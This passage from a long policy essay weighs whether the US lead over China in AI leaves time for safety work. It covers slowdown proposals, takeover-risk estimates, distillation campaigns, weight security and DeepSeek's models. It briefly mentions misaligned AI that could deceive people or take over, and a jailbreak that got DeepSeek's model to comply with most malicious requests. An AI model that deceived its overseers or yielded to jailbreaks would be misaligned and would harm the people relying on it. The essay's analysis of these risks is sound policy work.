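The third step requires researchers to have something useful to do with the time. Amodei says this was missing in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, an extra month is worth more now than it was when Sankar asked what six months would achieve, and it may be worth still more when models are closer to the dangerous ones. That is a reason to save some of the lead for later. But Greenblatt warns that if a government waits too long, research may be moving too fast for a slowdown to gain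 much.

### Whether a few months are enough

Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes that making the risk "very small" would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems helping them. He concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China, and his group would have the United States pause first to show that it is serious.

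Yet the group's fallback is close to Amodei's plan. If talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race, the group wants the United States to develop AI "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while trying to slow China down. So both the group and Amodei would use the American lead for safety. Lifland objects to relying on that lead before the United States has seriously tried for a deal.

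Greenblatt imagines that Anthropic is the leading company and has three months to spend on building powerful AI more carefully, which he considers an optimistic assumption for Anthropic. He guesses that the chance of an AI takeover would still be around 20 percent. He thinks the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, but he gives no figure and doesn't expect such a lead. Overall, he puts the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at about 40 percent.

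These numbers are one researcher's judgments, not the results of an experiment or simulation. The drop from 40 to 20 percent doesn't isolate the effect of a three-month lead, because the lower figure also assumes that a particular company is ahead. The three months are also a company's lead, which could be much shorter than its country's lead over China.

Amodei and Lifland also think more time would lower the risk, though they don't give percentages. Amodei thinks one or two extra years spent on alignment could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. They disagree mainly about how hard the remaining problem is and how much AI can speed up work on it, and neither has evidence that settles it.

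A short lead may still be worth spending on safety. The claim that four months won't make superintelligence safe is an argument for getting more time. It doesn't show that four months of safety work would achieve nothing, but it does count against the view that the lead is enough on its own.

### Competition between American companies

Several companies share the American lead. If Anthropic spent two months on safety while OpenAI and Google carried on, the country's lead over China might hardly change, but Anthropic could lose customers. Each company therefore has a reason to leave that work to the others. Amodei himself warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

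He answers that American companies, unlike China and the United States, are subject to a single government. As he told ChinaTalk, "If someone passes a law, we have to follow it." His September essay adds that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. This answers the objection only if such a law exists, and the accord that Trump and the company heads signed in September sets no limits on speed.

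A law that slowed everyone equally could still fail at the third step, because companies could use up the lead without making anything safer. During a waiting period, they could have staff work on products and sales, and under a compute cap, they could use the freed chips to serve paying customers.

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is partly meant to deal with this. The evaluators would be outsiders, from an organisation such as METR, with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and would examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun. Evaluators can report that a company has wasted the time, but making it do the safety work would require a rule, such as a minimum share of compute for safety.

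### Not knowing the balance

A country can only estimate its lead. In July 2026, estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed American models ranged from a little over one month to more than five, depending on the test. If the American government had allowed a three-month delay that summer, and the delay hadn't slowed Chinese developers, the United States would have ended up two months ahead by the highest estimate and almost two months behind by the lowest. Officials might not have learned which estimate was right until a Chinese company released a better model.

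Bauschard's objection to speaking of one general lead applies here too. He cares whether one side can, for example, carry out cyberattacks that the other can't detect or repair. He would ask whether an advantage works outside the tests, whether a country can deploy it at scale, and whether it will last beyond the next release. By this standard, the United States might have a year's lead to use for safety work in one field and no lead in another.

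The best reply is to use up only a little of the lead at a time. A government could begin with a short waiting period, test each new Chinese model as CAISI and UK AISI already do, and adjust the wait based on the results. Amodei's outline would let an agency lengthen the period, and a government could also let the agency shorten it. If American companies slowed too much, their advantage in compute would help them recover.

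This works less well if progress becomes very fast, or if Chinese companies hold back their best models. Both are reasons to keep a larger reserve, which leaves less of the lead to spend on safety. But if the lead is longer than it looks, a cautious government will take risks with its own systems that it had time to reduce.

### Chip controls and talks with Beijing

Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls". Those aims may conflict. Beijing denounced the three chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Greenblatt also dislikes Amodei's broader message that democracies should use AI to gain overwhelming power over authoritarian states. He thinks this message encourages those states to race harder and makes a mutually beneficial deal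 less likely.

Bauschard raises the more dangerous possibility that a very large American lead could provoke China. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report warned that if China believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

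Bessent argues the opposite. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, he said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He has a stake in that explanation, and Chinese leaders could have had their own reasons to talk. But later events give his view some support. Two months after Beijing attacked the chip measures, the White House was still able to take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller concession than slowing down, so it doesn't show that Beijing would accept a joint limit while Congress tightened the controls.

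In the formula, a month of extra lead from controls counts the same as a month by which China agrees to slow. If better chip tracking added two to four months to the lead but prevented the United States from getting a deal worth six months, the safety budget would be smaller than it would have been with the deal. Tracking has this drawback only if such a deal was available.

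## Stolen models and copied outputs

Chip laws and talks with Beijing change the balance slowly, but one successful theft could give China a frontier model overnight. In 2023 Jason Matheny told senators that the labs' weak security was the best argument for a pause. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls protection against Chinese theft a key factor in building a lead in models, and says nobody else in politics has pushed for it as hard as people worried about AI safety. Their views support the reply that weak security at American labs helps China more than safety rules would.

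Whether AI restraint would only hand an advantage to China depends partly on what leaks. A leak could expose a model's weights, the research methods behind it, or its outputs, which another company can distill into its own model.

### What a recipient gains and still lacks

Whoever steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. RAND points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the thief then needs only the model's architecture, or basic structure, which the weights may reveal, and the compute to run it. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, the training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens.

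Running one copy of a stolen model takes little compute, but running enough copies for a whole economy, or for thousands of research projects at once, takes a lot. If the United States has nine times China's compute, as Parrack estimates, American companies could run nine copies of the same model for every copy run in China.

A stolen model also goes out of date. Suppose a theft let China catch up with the United States, and China then did research with the same labour but a ninth of the compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, Chinese research would run at 37 percent of the American speed. After a year, China would have fallen about seven and a half months behind, unless it stole another model or learned from American work in some other way.

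Whoever receives a stolen method still needs chips, data and engineers to build a model, but can use the method to improve every model they train afterwards. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues report that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A year of such progress has the same effect as nearly tripling the number of chips. By Alexander's rule for converting compute into time, losing a year's worth of secret methods would shorten the United States' lead by about five to 11 months. American labs probably have much less than a year's worth to lose, because most advances reach China quickly anyway.

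A company that copies a model's outputs gets a large collection of good answers on which to train its own model, but not the weights or the training recipe. Copying saves it the time and money of producing those answers itself. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use this method, called distillation, to avoid investing in their own data. According to Anthropic, distillers still need a minimum amount of compute. They also need access to the model, so they usually have to wait until its developer releases it.

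### How secure the labs are

RAND sorts protection for model weights into five security levels, according to the attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it could probably stop | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Good practice everywhere, with weights kept only on servers |
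| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, specialised hardware and four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, and eight layers |

SL5 is meant for attackers such as a Chinese intelligence service that made stealing an American model a top priority. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The levels draw on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

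There is little recent public evidence about the labs' security. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said nobody had publicly stated where they stood. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the basic measures for protecting research methods. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so its writers seem to expect the work to take years. Amodei fears that the dangerous period could begin as early as March 2027.

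According to RAND, one leading model, and perhaps a second, had permanently leaked by 2024. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak was a Chinese theft. The best-documented cases involving China concern methods and outputs.

### Linwei Ding and the 2026 disclosures

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he took thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres between May 2022 and April 2023, while he had secret ties to Chinese technology companies. The files described how to build and run the large computing systems that train AI, but did not include a model's weights. The verdict doesn't show how much China gained, because a jury can convict someone of economic espionage without evidence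 that the theft helped anyone build a better model.

The distillation cases are much larger. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. On February 23, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

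Anthropic's numbers then grew quickly. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That campaign ran from April 22 to June 5 (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). By September Anthropic had counted five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, about 12 times the February figure, and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba (Begeek, 2026, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*). Better detection could account for some of the increase.

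The US government backed the companies on September 8. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their AI development strategy. The agencies wrote that distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

They also wrote that Moonshot had used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 about five weeks after Fable 5 came out, so unless it had earlier access to Fable 5, the data could only have influenced the last stage of K3's development.

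On September 30, OpenAI described another campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It had first seen the campaign in early July. The operators wanted the models' reasoning, which is normally hidden from users, because it can reveal more than the final answer. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence.

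The American companies have a commercial interest in these accusations, and the dates in the government's account conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1, but R1 came out months before GPT-5. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, dismissed Anthropic's complaint as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He told the state newspaper Global Times that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He is right that the technique is common, and American labs use it on their own models. But that doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies used fake accounts to copy other companies' models.

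It is harder to tell what the copying achieved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried to copy a model, but not how much development time it saved.

### What leakage does to the lead

In the formula for the lead, a theft reduces L, the lead itself. Continual copying also raises k, the pass-through, because it makes Chinese progress depend more on American progress.

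When the pass-through (k) is high, American developers lose less of their lead by slowing down and gain less by speeding up. If they speed up by three months, their lead grows by only 3 × (1 − k) months, because China gets part of the benefit. The table starts from a six-month lead and assumes that China does not choose to change its own pace.

| Pass-through | Lead after a three-month delay | Lead after a three-month speed-up |
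|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.8 | 5.4 months | 6.6 months |

With a pass-through of 0.8, American companies would have to speed up by five months to gain one month of lead. Anyone who says that Chinese labs survive by copying American models therefore implies, perhaps without meaning to, that a short American delay would shrink the lead only slightly.

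Nobody has measured how much US progress reaches Chinese labs through copying. In November, Ahmed warned that Chinese models might fall behind and partly blamed the crackdown on distillation, which would make sense if copying had been keeping Chinese labs close. But export controls were also tightening the supply of chips, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

Pass-through also depends on what a measure delays. If a government tests a model for thirty days before release, distillers have to wait thirty days longer to copy it, while its developer can keep using it for research. The American lead in capability could grow slightly. But this works only if the weights are secure, because a spy could steal them before the release.

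Better security would lengthen the US lead over China and lower the pass-through. Suppose that a leaky United States has a six-month lead and a pass-through of 0.5, while a secure one has a 12-month lead and no pass-through. Each month of delay would shorten the leaky country's lead by half a month and the secure country's by a full month, so either could delay for 12 months before China drew level. After a three-month delay, however, the leaky country would be 4.5 months ahead and the secure one would be nine months ahead.

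The 12-month lead is the low end of Anthropic's estimate. The company thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if the United States stops both distillation and evasion of its chip controls. The current lead is about four to eight months, so if Anthropic is right, those leaks together shorten it by at least four months. SB 53 sets the United States back a few days, and a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. On these figures, leakage helps China more than either rule would, though the comparison with the waiting period is less certain. Anthropic wants tighter controls, its estimate is a forecast, and part of the four months comes from smuggled chips and foreign data centres. A year-long pause could easily reduce the lead by more than the leaks do.

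### Whether a copier can overtake

Distillation is better for catching up than for getting ahead. A company can train its model to answer like Claude, but it needs its own research to make the model much better than Claude.

Kimi K3 shows that this limit isn't absolute. It trailed the best American models overall, yet it beat Fable 5 in front-end coding tests. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot had copied models from several American companies, so it could combine their strengths with its own work. K3 did much worse in the British and American governments' cyberattack tests. The safeguards on public American models may have left Moonshot with fewer useful answers to copy, in which case they also protected part of the American lead.

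The limit matters for long pauses. As Chinese developers got closer to the best American models, they would have less left to copy, and once they caught up, an American delay would no longer slow them down. The pass-through would therefore fall during a long pause, and if the formula uses one fixed value, it underestimates how much ground the United States would lose to China. After catching up, China would have to continue with less compute and no better models to copy, but it could still move ahead if the United States had stopped.

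Theft may also matter less than what American researchers publish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite two very valuable methods, the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and training with human feedback. Researchers published both in 2017, and anyone could use them. Even the agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. There is no good estimate of how much China has gained from published work and how much from theft. Both raise the pass-through, but better security can reduce only the part that comes from theft.

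### Security rules as restraint

Security slows developers down too. RAND found that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the lower levels. Protecting methods is harder still, because the secrets are in people's heads as well as on computers. At the highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe bans on remote work, travel restrictions and groups of researchers who may not share their work with one another. Separating groups is awkward in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several fields. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether the benefits justified these drawbacks, but those who wanted strong security generally did not deny them.

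Neither RAND report estimates in months how much tight security would slow American research. Suppose, for illustration, that it slows research by 10 percent, which would put it 1.2 months behind after a year. If the American lead is six months and China does not slow down as a result, the United States loses a fifth of its lead. The security is worth that loss if it lowers the chance of losing the whole lead to theft that year by more than 20 percentage points. For a rule that causes a three-day delay, the threshold is less than two points. Both thresholds would be higher if China could keep only part of what it gained from a theft.

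Rules like these restrain labs by limiting who may work on a model, where they may work and sometimes how fast. Unlike most restraint, they can leave the United States further ahead than it would be without them. Someone who rejects every measure that slows American labs must also reject these rules, including those that would stop Chinese spies.

SB 53 contains a mild version, a duty to report on security for unreleased weights. In Astral Codex Ten in 2025, Alexander called the law the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation on the books, but a duty to report is much weaker than a requirement to reach one of RAND's levels. A stricter law could forbid a company from training or using models above some capability until it reached SL3 or SL4. That would be close to the pause Matheny saw a case for in 2023, and its length would depend on how quickly the company improved its security.

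Governments could shorten such a pause by helping with security. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Both RAND reports, which Nevo co-wrote, conclude that the highest security levels may require help from national security agencies. Secure buildings, staff vetting and trustworthy suppliers can take years to arrange, so a company that waits until its model is valuable enough to justify a major Chinese operation to steal it may have to choose between a long delay and a serious risk of theft.

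## What the 2025 DeepSeek releases showed

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several hard tests. It had apparently cost only a few million dollars to train. Some opponents of AI regulation concluded that the American lead was too small to risk. Supporters of export controls and people who thought regulation had nothing to do with China's progress drew different conclusions.

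### How V3 and R1 worked

DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, on December 26, 2024. R1 followed on January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) lists six more releases that year, including a better R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December.

V3 was cheap to train mainly because it does little arithmetic for its size. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token because the token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. This design, called a mixture of experts, was not new, but DeepSeek pushed it further than others had. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory than the usual 16-bit ones.

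DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 export controls. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100 that American companies used, so DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work to let chips keep calculating while data moved between them.

R1 starts from V3's base model and adds reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how this worked. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and for mathematics and coding a program checked which ones were right. The training method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

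advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right ones. PPO, an older method, usually uses a second network of similar size to judge how well an answer is going, and DeepSeek's method saves memory and computing by leaving that network out.

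The team first tried this on the base model without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. After further training, R1 scored 79.8 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for the December 2024 version of o1. R1 did slightly worse than o1 in programming contests and much worse on short factual questions, where it got 30 percent right compared with o1's 47 percent.

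### What the $5.6 million covers

The famous cost figure comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Guo and colleagues calculated R1's cost the same way in the version of their paper that *Nature* published in September 2025.

| Stage | Hours on H800 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
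| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: training after that | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: trial version without worked solutions | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: making training examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: final version | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

Headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* gave only the cost of the R1 training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that this was in addition to about $6 million for the base model.

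DeepSeek said that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of data. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an earlier model in the R1 series. The table doesn't include that model's training or the preparatory experiments for R1 on older A100 chips.

For what it does cover, the figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip hours for a model like V3, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. A rougher check gives a similar answer. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

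6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Each chip would have done about 340 trillion operations a second over the reported pretraining hours. That is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, which is normal for a large training run.

DeepSeek as a whole needed far more money than the $5.6 million attributed to the V3 run. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, about 4 percent of that reported stock, for less than two months. The $5.6 million is roughly what someone who already knew exactly what to do would pay to repeat the run.

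### The reaction of investors and Washington

Investors feared that cheap Chinese models would threaten American companies, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent. Trump called the DeepSeek release a "wake-up call" for American industry. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. The same submission warned against state AI laws.

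Others in Washington wanted to know how DeepSeek had got its chips and whether it had copied American models, and the House Select Committee on China took up both questions in an April 2025 report. Officials have remained suspicious of the company. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an October 2026 order from the Department of Homeland Security that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement.

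### Amodei's case that V3 was on trend

About a week after R1 came out, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was neither a breakthrough nor a reason to drop the controls. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. The best American models he compared with V3 were about a year old, and he judged V3 to be worse by an amount that would halve the training cost. A company following the trend should therefore have spent about an eighth as much to train V3 as those models cost to train (4 × 2 = 8).

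Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of those American models, had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost between a ninth and a quarter as much. Whether that fits the trend depends on how fast costs were falling.

| How fast costs fall in a year | Expected saving for V3 |
|---|---|
| 1.68-fold, from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team | 3.4-fold |
| 2.8-fold, if the compute needed halves every eight months | 5.7-fold |
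| 4-fold, Amodei's guess in 2025 | 8-fold |

V3 was probably ahead of the slowest of these trends and close to the other two. If it was as good as the American models, the factor of two disappears and V3 looks better. Amodei had reason to play down a competitor, but he praised its engineering, and even the slowest trend doesn't support the claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost others billions. He thought the main news was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

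Amodei's numbers may also help explain how far behind DeepSeek was. He guessed that the leading American companies had two to three times as many chips. If costs fall fourfold each year, a company with half the chips reaches a given level of capability six months later, and one with a third of them nine or ten months later. This is close to his estimate that V3 was seven to ten months behind. The match may be partly luck, since it depends on his guess about the trend and on an unconfirmed chip count, but it is consistent with the view that chips account for much of the gap.

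Critics of export controls thought DeepSeek's success showed that the controls had failed or even forced the company to become more efficient. Amodei replied that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so scarcity was not the main cause of its innovations. Its reported stock consisted of H800s, which were legal until October 2023, H20s, which were still legal when he wrote, and H100s. The H100s had always been illegal, so DeepSeek must have smuggled any it had. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

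Amodei saw this mix as a sign that the controls were working, because DeepSeek would otherwise have had only H100s. But V3 was trained on chips that the first version of the rules had allowed. Since a good team achieved this under leaky controls, we can't tell from the episode how a Chinese developer would manage under tight ones.

### How much DeepSeek owed to American models

The House committee concluded, partly because of what OpenAI had told it, that DeepSeek had very probably used distillation to copy American models. Guo and colleagues wrote instead in the *Nature* paper that V3's base model had trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from them indirectly. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, the researchers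 described this as incidental. They also denied that R1's success had depended on rival models' outputs.

The way R1 learned gives that denial some support. In the first trial, the model improved by getting questions right, without worked solutions to imitate. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so the most useful material was hard to copy. DeepSeek published its method in enough detail for others to try it. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper, as saying that the company "basically showed its hand".

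Reviewers could judge the method, but they could not search all the data behind V3. DeepSeek's employees might have collected OpenAI's outputs, as the committee believed, even if most of the model's ability came from reinforcement learning. The much larger campaigns that American companies disclosed in 2026 concern later models and don't show what happened with this one.

DeepSeek also learned from American work by legal means. Its training method modifies PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. The release of o1-preview in September 2024 showed every competitor that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning, even though OpenAI kept its training method secret.

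A three-month delay at OpenAI would probably have delayed R1 by less than three months, because it seems unlikely that R1 depended entirely on o1-preview. DeepSeek had published its own version of the training method early in 2024, and it released a preview called R1-Lite on November 20, about two months after o1-preview. Some of the work was probably under way before OpenAI showed its results. The pass-through from a delay at OpenAI to one at DeepSeek was therefore probably above zero and below one, but a single case isn't enough for a more precise estimate.

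American labs could also learn from Chinese ones. Amodei expected them to adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency methods that they had not already found. If the United States slowed down but could learn from Chinese publications, it would lose less ground than the formula for the lead implies. The benefit would be small while Chinese developers were behind, and larger if they caught up and kept publishing.

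### CAISI's evaluation in September 2025

The first detailed government comparison came eight months after R1's release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1, its May update and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

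NIST did not express the gap in months. Epoch AI estimated that V3.2, released in December, was eight months behind, so "far behind" overstates the gap. The results still count against the idea that R1 had ended the American lead.

DeepSeek's models were not especially cheap to use. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average. This does not contradict the low training figure for V3, because it measures the cost of running a model, but neither number is enough to determine who is more efficient.

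CAISI also found that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. With a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Guo and colleagues had rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and recommended combining it with a separate system for controlling risk, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave that system out. These findings support one part of the China argument, that Chinese companies may release systems with fewer protections than American ones. The weak safeguards didn't stop people from adopting DeepSeek's models, whose downloads had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

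### Whether a safety law would have mattered

R1 makes the American lead look very short. It came out four months after o1-preview and only 34 days after the version of o1 it roughly matched. People who say the United States has no time to spare can reasonably cite the 34-day gap.

But some rules would not have eliminated even a lead that short. Alexander estimates that disclosure laws, audits and chip tracking would together cause a delay of three to six days. If China had not been delayed as well, that would have used up less than a fifth of the 34-day lead. A two-month waiting period could have used up all of it. Whether the lead is 34 days or eight months, its shortness is a good objection to some measures and a poor one to others.

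Critics of the China argument say, correctly, that regulation could not have caused DeepSeek to catch up, because the United States had no binding federal safety law at the time. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 three months before V3 came out. The closest thing to a federal rule was President Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to report very large training runs but did not stop any. DeepSeek itself had to follow China's stricter rules on public releases.

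The DeepSeek episode doesn't prove that an American safety law would have been harmless. The United States might have lost more ground with one, and there was no such law in the episode whose effect anyone could measure.

DeepSeek's models reveal a weakness in how lawmakers decide which companies to cover. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold, and its reported cost was about an eighteenth of the $100 million threshold in SB 1047. R1 added only about 5 percent to the chip hours. Neither bill would have covered an American start-up that trained the same two models and nothing larger. Laws like these can miss a capable model, but they also leave small, efficient competitors free to move quickly, which weakens the charge that they hold back the whole American industry.

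### DeepSeek's 2026 models and the early forecasts

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The company's own tests put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, on tests that CAISI chose before it saw the results. It nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, but scored 46 percent to GPT-5.5's 79 percent on a partly secret set of abstract puzzles.

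CAISI combined its tests into one scale, on which V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90 percent of the time. However, V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

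V4.1-Flash, released on September 10, made the gap look much smaller. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), DeepSeek reported that the model outscored Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. Bloomberg Intelligence based its estimate of a 3 percent gap on the model's LiveBench score, 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). Only three of the top 15 models on that ranking were Chinese.

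The price gap was much larger. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives DeepSeek's off-peak price as $0.60 per million output tokens, against $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Opus 5. Early outside tests gave more support to the claim that V4.1-Flash was good value than to the claim that it was the most capable model. DeepSeek says an October update made it faster. Even so, Ahmed warned in November of a gap of up to nine months, which is within the seven to ten months that Amodei gave for V3 almost two years earlier.

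The fear that any restraint would end the American lead has not come true so far. SB 53 had been in force for almost four months when CAISI measured V4 Pro's eight-month lag. This is weak evidence about stronger measures, because the law probably slowed American developers by only a few days.

Investors who sold Nvidia shares because they expected cheaper training to reduce demand for chips misjudged how developers would use the savings. Amodei had predicted that companies would spend them on training better models, and DeepSeek seems to be doing so. 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reported in November 2026 that the company had raised 105.5 billion yuan, or roughly $15 billion. That is more than 2,000 times the reported cost of training V3.

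Amodei's forecast about reasoning models was only partly right. He thought R1 had matched o1 so quickly because reinforcement learning was new and still cheap, and that few companies would keep up once it became expensive. DeepSeek did fall further behind the frontier than it had been in January 2025, but the field did not narrow as he expected, because Moonshot AI and Z.ai also built strong models.

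His largest forecast is still unresolved. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips, which China could get only if the controls failed.

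## Whether China would slow down too

If China chose to slow its own AI development, American restraint would use up less of the American lead, or none of it. People who make the China argument assume that China would not slow down. Those who disagree often quote a Chinese official on the dangers of AI, but a speech requires almost no sacrifice. A law that burdens a country's own companies is better evidence of what its government would accept, and a decision to hold back a model it could have had is stronger evidence still.

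China would not have to match an American delay month for month. Part of the delay reaches Chinese developers anyway through the pass-through, k, so the lead stays the same if China chooses to slow by:

r = (1 − k)d

Suppose a waiting period delayed American developers by two months, and half of that delay carried over to Chinese developers. The American lead would then stay the same if China deliberately slowed down by one more month.

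The table ranks the evidence by how much it costs China to give.

| Evidence | Cost to China | What existed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and plans | Almost nothing | Repeated warnings about risk and calls for human control |
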